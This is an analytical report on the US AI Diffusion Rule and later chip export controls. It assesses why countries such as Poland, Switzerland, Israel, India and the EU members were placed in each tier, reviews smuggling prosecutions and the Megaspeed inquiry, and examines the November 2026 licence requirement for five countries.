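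The quota would not have hurt Poland at first. Wójtowicz and Zaręba estimated that the country had about 5,000 advanced chips, a tenth of its allocation, mainly in universities and research centres. According to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), Standerski expected no harm in 2025 or 2026 but foresaw a long-term problem.

Poland's spending plans give an idea of when the limit might have started to matter. CSIS prices 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. The 1 billion zloty (€235 million) that the government had announced for AI would have bought fewer than 10,000. But it also planned to put 4.5 billion zloty into an AI Fund in 2025, enough for more than 40,000 if it had spent everything on chips. (It was unlikely to: the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza pointed out that the money was not reserved for AI.)

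The risk of diversion could justify the placement. CSIS lists Eastern European partners among the countries flagged as diversion risks, but doesn't say who flagged them or on what evidence. The most likely basis is transit trade, since Poland and the three Baltic states all border Russia or Belarus, which are under US arms embargoes, and a smuggler there has only one customs post to get past.

But Finland and Norway border Russia too, and BIS put both in the first tier. To justify treating Poland and the Baltic states differently, BIS would have needed evidence that their customs services catch less smuggling than Finland's and Norway's, and it published none. In their CEPA article, Chavez and Eitel asked the US government to state any such concerns publicly and to work out security baselines that the four countries could meet.

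### Portugal

Spain is the obvious comparison for Portugal. Both are in the EU and all four multilateral export control regimes, and Portugal was a founding member of NATO, which Spain joined only in 1982.

Diane Rinaldo, a former acting head of the US telecommunications agency NTIA, made Portugal's case in a column for The Washington Times (2025). Rinaldo wrote that Portugal had banned the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from its networks, and that it hosts the Lajes air base and subsea cables to North America. Rinaldo's main commercial example was Start Campus, a $40 billion data-centre project with no Chinese or Russian investors, staff or contractors.

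An air base makes Portugal a valuable ally but is weak evidence of where chips end up. The network ban is more relevant, because an intruder could use compromised equipment to reach a data centre remotely. The ownership of Start Campus is a reason to trust that company, and the rule already allowed for that by letting the company apply to become an approved national operator with its own allocation.

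None of this shows how well Portugal stops re-exports. The strongest reason for caution is probably Chinese investment elsewhere in the economy, such as state-owned China Three Gorges' stake in the electricity company EDP. But owning shares in a power company doesn't give an investor access to chips, and BIS did not cite Chinese investment as a reason for Portugal's placement.

### Switzerland

BIS put Ireland in the first tier but not Switzerland, although both countries are neutral, outside NATO, and members of all four export control regimes. CSIS suggests that Switzerland's neutrality kept it out, but neutrality alone doesn't explain why the two were treated differently.

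The Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce told its members in March 2025, "No basis has been given for the categorization," and warned of harm to the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. Swissinfo reported that the government's economic secretariat began talks with the US authorities and that Switzerland later hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington. It also quoted a call for Switzerland to prove its reliability by offering additional guarantees.

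Switzerland is the only case in which public documents contain a specific and plausible ground for the placement, although BIS did not cite it. On 13 December 2024, a month before BIS announced the rule, the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged in *Export controls* (2024) that Switzerland's most important trading partners had drawn up national control lists for new technologies because geopolitical tensions were making international agreement difficult. The Council ordered changes to bring Swiss controls back into line with theirs. According to its *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025), it adopted the new controls on 2 April 2025, with effect from 1 May.

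In January 2025, Swiss controls on some new technologies lagged behind those of the country's main partners, and BIS could reasonably have counted that against Switzerland under a conduct criterion. That reason would have applied for about three and a half months. Switzerland's new controls took effect two weeks before 15 May, when companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule had no procedure for promoting Switzerland to the first tier. BIS also did not show that all 18 first-tier governments had the newer controls in January.

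Swissinfo mentions another US concern, that Chinese companies would evade the restrictions by setting up subsidiaries abroad. This is a weak reason for restricting Swiss companies, because BIS already required a licence for such subsidiaries.

### Israel

Israel and Taiwan have a similar status on the older lists. Neither belongs to any of the four regimes, and both are in Country Group A:6. Yet Taiwan was in the first tier and Israel in the second.

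The Israeli industry objected partly because of its own role in making chips. Intel develops its Gaudi AI processors in Israel, so Israeli buyers might have needed a US licence for chips designed in their own country, as Tom's Hardware's *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license* pointed out. Small orders needed no licence, so one industry source was exaggerating in expecting every processor bound for Israel to need US approval. Eli Greenbaum, a lawyer with an Israeli firm, thought the rule might lead start-ups to set up in the United States or Britain instead.

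The best available argument for Israel's placement is that it does not belong to the export control regimes, whose members at least agree to coordinate their controls. BIS could then have made an exception for Taiwan because Taiwanese factories make most of the chips in question, so a quota there would make little sense. That reasoning would be coherent, but BIS did not say it had used it. BIS also did not publicly raise concerns about Israeli enforcement or Israeli companies' ties to China.

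### India

India had a stronger formal claim to the first tier than Israel, because BIS had promoted it to Country Group A:5 in 2018. BIS still put India in the second tier in 2025.

CSIS expected India to suffer more than any country except Malaysia. It estimated India's planned data-centre capacity at about 3 gigawatts, and Reliance Industries chairman Mukesh Ambani had announced a campus of that size in Gujarat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 49,900 in the national allocation would use about 35 megawatts, or perhaps 70 with servers, networking and cooling, which is just over 2% of 3 gigawatts. The real shortfall would have been smaller, because data centres also do work that doesn't need AI chips, and US cloud companies with universal approval could have filled many of them without using India's allocation.

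CSIS attributes India's placement to its "legacy of nonalignment", a status criterion that is a poor guide to whether chips will be diverted. India's trade with Russia is a better reason. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned several Indian companies over goods sent to Russia, so US officials had some evidence of diversion to an embargoed country. But sanctions on individual companies don't show how well the Indian government enforces its export controls overall, and BIS published no assessment of that.

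### The Gulf states

The rule loosened one restriction on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose buyers would no longer need a licence for small quantities of chips. It put the UAE in the same tier as Poland, which raised the UAE's standing and lowered Poland's.

CSIS thought the UAE would welcome the added clarity after months of negotiating a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42. The UAE also already had a memorandum of understanding with the United States. But the ceiling on chip imports was a problem for G42 and its data-centre business Khazna, which planned 406 megawatts of capacity across 13 campuses and eventually 5 gigawatts across the Middle East. CSIS expected Gulf governments to privately resent that such plans depended on Washington's goodwill.

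The strongest argument for restricting the Gulf states is the amount of computing power that could be misused there. Their cheap energy and patient state capital attract very large data centres. CSIS also places them outside Western intelligence-sharing arrangements and warns that the United States cannot easily insulate such locations from Beijing's reach. A customer with hidden Chinese ties could rent more computing power from one gigawatt campus than a smuggler could move out in years. This capability criterion fits the purpose of the controls better than nonalignment or neutrality does. However, it doesn't explain why Portugal or Latvia should be in the same tier, and BIS never gave this reason for restricting any Gulf country. The United States later dealt with the Gulf states through separate agreements.

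### Switzerland and Yemen in one tier

The second tier also treated very different countries alike. Switzerland and Yemen had the same national allocation, and Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second tier’* (2025) noted that Poland was in a group with Mongolia and Nigeria. BIS had tightened the rules for Switzerland and eased them for Yemen. Yemeni buyers had needed a licence since 2023 because Yemen is in Country Group D:4, whereas Swiss buyers had not.

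A defender of the rule could answer that the tier was only a starting point, and that BIS grouped countries broadly because it intended to make finer distinctions between companies. A secure Swiss data-centre operator could win approval and receive its own allocation, and the Swiss government could negotiate to double the national one. Few companies in Yemen, which has been at war since 2014, could meet the US standard for cloud security. Yemen's national allocation would also have mattered little, because it is hard to imagine anyone installing 50,000 H100s there.

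The defence is weaker for small orders. A new company in Yemen could have bought 1,699 H100s a year, worth about $42 million at CSIS's price, on the same terms as ETH Zurich. The seller would have had to check the buyer and obtain a signed certificate, but had 30 days after the export to submit it to BIS, so BIS might have learned of a suspicious order only after the chips had left. The shared tier was therefore arguably too loose for countries like Yemen and too strict for Switzerland.

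### The division of the European Union

The rule placed ten EU members in the first tier and 17 in the second, though all 27 share a single market in which goods move without customs checks. The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and argued that unrestricted sales to all of it were in the US interest.

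Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the single market and undermined the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). They also wanted to know why the United States had split the member states. Commission trade official Leopoldo Rubinacci told a parliamentary committee on 19 February 2025 that "The United States has simply not given us an explanation for their choice" (Agence Europe, *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*).

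To see what the split could have meant in practice, suppose a cloud company in Munich lawfully buys 5,000 H100s and later wants to use them to serve customers in Poland. No customs officer would stop the lorry. Under US law, though, moving the chips to another country is a re-export, and BIS's licence requirement covered re-exports as well as exports. The company's signed statement also barred it from passing the chips to anyone outside the first tier without BIS authorisation. Its options would have been these:

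- **Sell the chips to a Polish company.** This needs a licence, and the 5,000 chips use up about a tenth of Poland's allocation. Under the small-order exception, up to 1,699 a year could go to one Polish buyer without a licence.
- **Move them to its own data centre in Poland.** This also needs a licence, unless the company has universal approval. Because the company has its headquarters in the first tier, BIS would presume approval, and the rule's preamble sets no quantity limit on that presumption.
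- **Leave them in Munich and rent them out.** Polish customers can use the chips over a network without a licence, as long as the company doesn't provide enough computing power to train a frontier model.

A Polish company could therefore have used all 5,000 chips in Munich, but would have faced a quota on owning them in Warsaw. It would still have needed a licence to open its own data centre in Munich with those chips, because BIS excluded companies with a parent outside the first tier from first-tier treatment. Two data centres in Munich, doing the same work under the same customs service, would have had different rights to buy chips if only one had such a parent.

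The split makes some sense as a precaution against physical smuggling. The EU has a common list of controlled goods, but national authorities issue export licences and investigate violations, so enforcement can differ between members. The paperwork would also have let BIS see how many chips were going to Poland and hold the Munich company responsible if any disappeared.

A smuggler, however, would ignore the paperwork. A chip travelling by road from Germany to Belarus leaves the EU through Poland, Lithuania or Latvia, all second-tier countries. If their customs services are weak, chips in Germany are also at risk, and if they are strong, transit trade is no reason to restrict Poland. National tiers inside a customs union can limit how many chips a country lawfully holds, but they can't stop chips in first-tier members from being smuggled out through second-tier ones.

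DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for the technology industry, asked the United States to treat the EU as a single entity in the first tier. The free movement of goods within the EU is a reason to treat all 27 members alike, but not a reason to put them in the first tier, and a cautious official could put them all in the second. DIGITALEUROPE based its case for the first tier on shared values, markets and security interests, and offered no evidence on how well members enforce export controls.

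The split also worried researchers, and Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. Researchers from second-tier countries could still have used a machine in a first-tier country for most work, because the restriction on renting out computing power applied only to frontier work. Plans to build a large machine in a second-tier country were at greater risk.

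When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it said the rule "would have undermined US diplomatic relations with dozens of countries", in a statement quoted in PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. This objection concerns how countries would react to the tiers and leaves open whether BIS had misjudged any country's risk. In a later trade deal that treated the EU as one buyer, the EU pledged to buy $40 billion of US AI chips and to stop them leaking to "destinations of concern", according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy*.

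### Would the second tier have pushed countries towards China?

Some critics worried more about excluded countries turning to other suppliers than about fairness. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) describes restricting US sales as "a surefire way" to push companies into alliances that include stronger technology ties with China. It names Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE as countries able to invest in other sources of computing power. Polish industry experts gave a similar warning in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025).

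The main reply is that China had too few chips to sell. CSIS cited estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. It also cited a projection that China would have produced 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while US companies would deploy 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States alone. CSIS expected China to serve its own buyers first.

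On these figures, matching the peak speed of one country's allocation of 49,900 H100s would take roughly 123,000 to 176,000 Ascend 910Bs, or 7% to 10% of the projected Chinese output. Supplying 10 to 15 countries on this scale would have used up all of it, and the second tier had about 150. The faster 910C would let China supply more countries, but poorer software would make the chips less useful in practice. China could perhaps have supplied a few favoured customers, but it could not have replaced the United States as a general supplier in 2025.

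It is less certain that this is still true in late 2026, because the projection stops at the end of 2025 and CSIS cautioned that the gap might narrow. BIS expected extra licence applications when it relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026, which is some indirect evidence that it is still true. If Chinese companies still wanted US chips, domestic manufacturers were probably not meeting demand at home and would have had little commercial reason to export in bulk. The Chinese government could still choose to supply selected countries for political reasons. It is unknown how the second tier would have affected buying decisions, because BIS never enforced the rule.

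Countries could also move away from the United States without buying Chinese chips. CSIS thought second-tier countries were more likely to slowly build a "mid-tier" alternative of their own, using specialised chips and freely available AI models. Many of those models would be Chinese, so China could gain influence even if it had no chips to spare. But the rule also discouraged reliance on China, since operators that wanted approval for large purchases had to remove Chinese equipment from their supply chains.

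The risk of losing customers to China was greatest in rich or populous countries that already dealt with both China and the United States, such as the UAE and India, and much smaller in Poland or Estonia, whose governments depend on the United States for their defence. If BIS had chosen tiers to keep buyers away from Chinese suppliers, it would have had more reason to be generous to the Gulf states than to US allies, which is nearly the opposite of what its test of common security interests implies.

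## Why does a country label fit the risk badly?

Companies buy AI chips, and a company's country is weak evidence of what it will do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could therefore have removed only some of the anomalies in the AI Diffusion Rule by learning more about each country. Country labels fit the risk badly for at least five reasons. Three come with any scheme of this kind: differences between companies in the same country, conflicts between a company's location and its headquarters, and the abrupt change in restrictions at each tier's boundary. The other two, the reuse of old lists and the equal national quotas, were choices that BIS could have made differently.

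### Careful and careless buyers in one country

Diversion happens when somebody at a particular company sells or moves particular chips. Suppose that countries A and B each have 100 data-centre operators, and that two in A and six in B would divert chips. B is three times as risky as A, which is probably a clearer difference than officials could establish in practice. A licence requirement for B alone covers six of the eight dishonest operators, but it also covers 94 honest ones, and the two dishonest operators in A can still buy freely.

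Until November 2026, most buyers in Singapore needed no licence. The country rules therefore treated Megaspeed, a cloud company based there that US authorities had been investigating since 2024, the same way as a hospital. Nvidia judged the company separately and put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

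A Singaporean hospital now needs a licence for AI chips, whatever its record, because BIS has added the whole country to its list. US-headquartered companies are exempt. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that there are about 6,000 US firms in Singapore. Two neighbouring data centres can therefore face different rules because of where their owners are headquartered, however well either guards its chips.

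BIS does look at individual companies elsewhere in the supply chain. The day after it published the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), aimed at factories that make and package chips for other companies. These factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip if its designer is not "approved" or "authorized". Country still matters, because BIS narrowed the ways of overcoming that presumption in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster explain that the change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

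### When location and headquarters disagree

A data centre in Malaysia can belong to a company headquartered in Beijing. A test based on location and a test based on headquarters then lead to different results for the same chips. BIS has used both tests since 2023, and exporters have not always known how they interact.

The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023. It covers companies anywhere in the world that have a parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security originally placed it among the "end-user" controls, which depend on who receives an item. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into the section on destinations, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement.

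That move caused trouble four months later, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The older test was now part of a requirement that BIS would mostly ignore, and some exporters asked BIS whether a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy chips without a licence.

On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion by classing the non-enforcement announcement as a "rule". This meant the announcement could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), who describe the decision in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought it would change little in practice because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

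On 31 May 2026, BIS told the exporters that they still needed the licence, because the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. BIS also let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had until further notice, but Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that it did not define "bona fide". According to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), Nvidia already knew about the licence requirement from a letter.

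The changes are easiest to follow for two imaginary buyers of H100s in Kuala Lumpur, one with a Chinese parent and one with a Malaysian parent:

| Period | Chinese parent | Malaysian parent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No licence based on country | No licence |
| From 17 November 2023 | Licence | No licence |
| AI Diffusion Rule as written | Licence | Licence above the small-order limit |
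| May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence, but some exporters were unsure | No licence in practice |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence | Licence |

For a control aimed at Chinese companies, the location of a buyer's headquarters is usually a better guide than the location of the chips. A parent can direct its subsidiary's purchases and use its computers over a network, so it matters little whether those computers are in Malaysia or Germany. BIS added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company, to the Entity List in November 2026. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes it as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Its location alone would have let it buy AI chips freely until that month, but it had already needed a licence for three years because of its parent.

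The AI Diffusion Rule extended the headquarters test far beyond China, so that even an Austrian parent company could disqualify a company in Berlin from first-tier treatment. That condition is harder to defend on security grounds, since the United States was not trying to keep chips from Austria's army. It mainly stopped companies from second-tier countries from avoiding their national quotas by buying chips in first-tier countries, so it was justified only to the extent that the quotas were.

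Headquarters location is also a status criterion, and it doesn't account for who a company's customers are. A company headquartered in Singapore counts as Singaporean even if all its customers are Chinese. BIS addressed this in November 2026 by looking at the headquarters of a data centre's large customers as well as that of its owner.

Whether such rentals were lawful before then is disputed. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that it was not illegal for data centres in the region to supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until BIS acted. But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. A company that set up such a data centre in 2025 may have followed every rule as its lawyers understood it and still be at risk.

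### A missile list used for chips

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its chip controls to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in A:5 or A:6. Membership in D:4, the missile-technology group, may be good evidence about a country's interest in rockets, but the chip controls were aimed at China's armed forces.

The change brought in Yemen, which was on the missile list but had hardly any data centres. It did not bring in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which were on none of the lists. Three years later, BIS named exactly these five as destinations with an "unacceptable risk of diversion", having come to regard them as the most worrying additions.

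That comparison is a little unfair to the officials of 2023. Some of the risk may have moved to the five countries because they were not on the lists, since smugglers have a reason to prefer countries where the buyer needs no licence. Any fixed list creates this incentive, even one made for chips, but a borrowed list has the additional problem that nobody maintains it with chips in mind.

The exemption for A:5 and A:6 countries makes the scope even odder. Israel is in D:4, which brought it under the chip controls, but it is also in A:6, so its buyers needed no licence, while buyers in most other D:4 countries in the Middle East did. This result came from two borrowed lists, and nobody had to decide how well Israel guards AI chips.

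Reusing a list is practical because exporters already know the groups and have built them into their software. One commenter on the 2022 controls complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand them, and BIS said one of its goals for the 2023 version was to make them less complex. Reusing a list is also faster. BIS argued that delaying the 2022 controls by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment, and drawing up a new list of countries could take at least that long.

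These are good reasons for using the old groups as a stopgap, but they don't support keeping them as strongly. BIS went back to the groups after the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster describe the November 2026 rule as restoring the licence requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5, so a country's access to AI chips again depends partly on how officials assessed its missiles in the past.

### The same quota for India and Malta

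India and Malta each had the second tier's standard allocation of about 49,900 H100-equivalents. India has roughly 1.45 billion people and Malta about 570,000, which gives:

India: 49,900 / 1,450 = about 34 chips per million people

Malta: 49,900 / 0.57 = about 87,500 chips per million people

Malta's allocation was one chip for every 11 people and India's was one for every 29,000, so Malta's was about 2,500 times as large per person. The ratio would have stayed the same if both governments had given assurances and doubled their allocations.

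An equal quota makes some sense if the aim is to limit the damage from any one country. A Chinese laboratory can do as much with 49,900 chips diverted from Malta as with 49,900 from India. On this view, a country's population is irrelevant, and the quota limits how much computing power the United States can lose through a single weak customs service.

But the quota would not have limited the total, because the allocations for the roughly 150 countries in the second tier added up to about 7.5 million H100-equivalents. The quota was also loosest where local demand was lowest. The rule treated an order for 49,900 chips the same way in India and Malta. Hospitals, banks and universities in India could easily use that many, so the order would be unremarkable. In Malta, most of the chips would presumably serve customers abroad, so an official would want to examine the order.

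Dividing chips by population alone would not work either. If India and Malta combined their allocations and split them by population, Malta would get 39 chips. A government that wanted quotas to reflect demand would need a measure such as existing data-centre capacity or the size of the economy, and each measure would favour different countries.

### The step at the boundary

None of the likely public lists separates Ireland from Austria, but the AI Diffusion Rule gave them very different access to chips. An Irish company could have ordered 50,000 H100s in Dublin without a licence. The same order by an Austrian company in Vienna would have exceeded Austria's entire allocation through 2027.

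BIS may have found a real difference between the two, but a small difference is hard to measure, and this one had a very large effect. Suppose officials score countries from 0 to 100 on how well they prevent diversion, and those with at least 70 enter the first tier. One country's true score is 71 and another's is 69. Officials have to estimate both scores, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points. That would be very accurate for something as vague as the quality of customs enforcement.

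The better country fails if the error is worse than minus one point, which is one-fifth of a standard deviation. The chance of that is about 42%, and the weaker country has the same chance of passing. Near the boundary, even entirely honest officials could do little better than a coin toss, yet the result decides whether a country's companies can buy chips without limit.

Every rule with a threshold has this problem. Someone a day too young for a driving licence is no worse a driver than someone who has just reached the minimum age, and few people call driving ages unjust. The problem is serious for tiers because the difference in treatment is large and lasts a long time. The young driver waits a day, whereas Austria had no procedure for moving up a tier.

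### Where investigators have found diversion

Court cases give some idea of where chips actually leak. In their joint statement of November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. These five US prosecutions from 2025 and 2026 give a sense of the amounts and routes:

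- **Texas.** A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The chips went to China, Hong Kong and other destinations. Prosecutors have charged two more people, who are presumed innocent.
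- **New York.** Prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers worth billions of dollars, as the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out. Reuters reporters Singh, Freifeld and Nellis give the amount as at least $2.5 billion and the alleged route as Taiwan, then other countries in Southeast Asia, then China. One defendant co-founded the server maker Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge.
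- **Florida.** Four people face charges over 400 older A100 chips that allegedly reached China through Malaysia. US authorities blocked further shipments through Thailand, including 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s, according to StratNews Global's *U.S. Charges Four in Illegal Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.
- **A planned purchase in California.** In a case that MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes, three defendants allegedly tried to buy chips worth millions of dollars from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.
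- **A California exporter.** Prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens in August 2025 with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China over almost three years, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

In at least three of the five, the alleged route ran through a third country. Sorted by the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, and counting a case in each tier it touched, those three look like this:

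| Tier of the transit country | Cases | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Taiwan |
| Second | 3 | Thailand (two cases), Malaysia, unnamed countries in Southeast Asia |
| Third | 0 | None |

(The unnamed countries are probably in the second tier, though one or two in the region have been under US arms embargoes.)

A second-tier country appears in all five cases, which seems to support BIS. But the New York case accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the total alleged value, and its route began in Taiwan, where the AI Diffusion Rule would have let local companies buy without limit. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* also gives Taiwan as the first stop. The goods then passed through Southeast Asia, so weak checks in either place could have let them leak.

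All five cases also began in the United States, where a domestic buyer needs no export licence. Tiers for foreign countries can do little about a defendant who buys chips in the US and lies on the shipping documents, so US customs and US sellers have to deal with that problem.

Three cases are too few to rank countries, and they aren't a random sample. Prosecutors bring charges where they have evidence and can arrest somebody, so the cases are more likely to involve schemes with a member in the United States. Prosecutors may also look harder at Southeast Asia because they already suspect it. And a busy trading hub can have more cases than a quiet one even if its traders are more honest. A country that imports a million chips and loses 20,000 to smuggling has a leakage rate of 2%. One that imports 10,000 and loses 1,000 has a rate of 10%, so each chip sent there is at greater risk, but the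 first country adds more to the total that reaches China and will probably appear in more indictments.

Court cases also miss what went undetected, and estimates of that are shaky. Tolomia cites one from Reuters, whose source in the chip supply chain thought that Chinese companies' overseas units had bought hundreds of thousands of chips during the year when exporters were unsure about the headquarters test. Even 200,000 would be four times the national allocation of a second-tier country.

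It would also exceed the total in the five prosecutions. At CSIS's price of $25,000 per H100, the alleged $2.5 billion and the $160 million in Texas would buy at most about 106,000 chips, and fewer in practice because servers contain other parts. But the larger figure comes from a single anonymous source with no published method. It also counts purchases without a licence, so it doesn't show how many of the chips entered China. If it is roughly right, more chips got through because of confusion about a rule than because of the smuggling in these cases.

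### The Megaspeed inquiry

The US has not charged Megaspeed, the company in the best-known suspected diversion case. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it denies wrongdoing. Commerce investigators opened the inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

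On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had occurred. BIS can list a company because of such a risk, without the proof that a conviction would need.

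Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore's investigators had released Megaspeed's former chief executive because "there was no basis for further prosecution", but that the inquiry into the company was continuing (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Megaspeed has begun its own inquiry into its export practices (The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

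Megaspeed faces two accusations that are easy to confuse. One is that it sent chips to China, which would be diversion. The other, which Stan reports, is that it rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres outside China. The second could be true even if every chip were still in its rack, so an inventory would help to settle only the first.

If prosecutors prove diversion, the case will be evidence against the second tier, where all seven listed companies are. It will also be evidence against judging by country at all, because investigators and Nvidia had singled out the company well over a year before BIS restricted Singapore.

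### What a company's country can still reveal

A company's country still matters, because only a government can run customs checks at its ports, let foreign inspectors into a warehouse and prosecute smugglers under its own law. Singaporean officers helped with the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed. In a country whose government refused such help, BIS would have had to judge a similar company from sales records and rumours.

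Governments also differ in how they respond to suspicious purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore has charged an executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. A trader who expects to be prosecuted has a reason to turn down a suspicious order that a trader elsewhere might accept. This deterrent also applies to companies unknown to US officials, including ones that do not exist yet.

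This last point is probably the strongest argument for using countries. Listing a company is slow, and its owners can quickly found another. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after the inspection. A licence requirement for a whole country covers the replacement company from its first order, but it also covers everyone else in that country.

A company's country is most useful when officials know nothing else about the company. Take the imaginary countries from earlier, where 2% of operators in A and 6% in B would divert chips. Now suppose that BIS inspects operators, and that 95% of honest ones pass but only 20% of dishonest ones do. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an operator in B is dishonest even though it passed is:

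(0.06 × 0.20) / (0.06 × 0.20 + 0.94 × 0.95) = about 1.3%

For an operator in A that passed, the figure is about 0.4%. Among operators that passed, those in B are still riskier, but the gap has shrunk from four percentage points to less than one. An operator in B that passed is also less risky than an uninspected operator in A, at 2%. If a government still treated every buyer in B more strictly than every buyer in A, it would be ignoring the inspection results.

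Another reason to classify by country is that it puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in November 2026 that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export rules. A company can improve its own security but can't fix a customs service. The threat of a worse label gives the government a reason to fix it, but only if the government believes that better enforcement would earn it a better label.

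BIS would also have to interpret evidence of enforcement carefully. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that US agencies gave its investigators little help despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, according to Garekar, so a slow investigation there may be either government's fault. The number of known cases can also mislead, because a country that inspects warehouses and prosecutes traders will uncover more smuggling than one that doesn't. If BIS simply counted cases, it would give the worse label to the country that had done more to stop diversion.

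## Why did the United States single out five countries in November 2026?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Its rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, introduced a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to any of the five. Public evidence gives this explanation some support for the four Southeast Asian countries but almost none for Brazil.

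### What sellers to the five countries now need

Before the rule, most buyers in the five countries could import AI chips without asking the US government. Now sellers need a licence for exports from the United States, re-exports from third countries and transfers within each of the five. A dealer in Kuala Lumpur with chips already in a warehouse would therefore need one to sell them to a data centre across town. (There is a conditional 30-day grace period, but only for shipments that were already on their way.)

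According to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026), the restriction covers chips that American companies developed, even if factories in other countries made them. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its "foreign direct product" rule for these chips. Under that rule, the United States claims control over certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

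A licence requirement lets Washington approve or refuse each sale on its own security criteria, but Queiroz (2026) stresses in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that it is not an embargo. How much it hurts buyers depends on the standard BIS uses to review applications. BIS announced case-by-case review for a separate control on data centres, but its summary of the five-country requirement gives no standard. If BIS presumes approval, as it did for most countries in Country Group D:4 after October 2023, buyers in the five countries will mainly face paperwork and delay. Under case-by-case review, a Malaysian company could build a data centre without knowing whether it would get the chips for it.

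### What is a normal risk?

BIS doesn't define "normal" in its summary of the rule when it calls the risk "higher-than-normal". If normal means the median country, about half of all countries are above it by definition, so the phrase can't explain a list of five. Later in the same document, BIS calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a different test because a country can be riskier than most and still be acceptable. BIS doesn't say in either passage whether it is measuring the share of a country's chips that leak or the total number, which matters a lot for a busy trading hub like Singapore.

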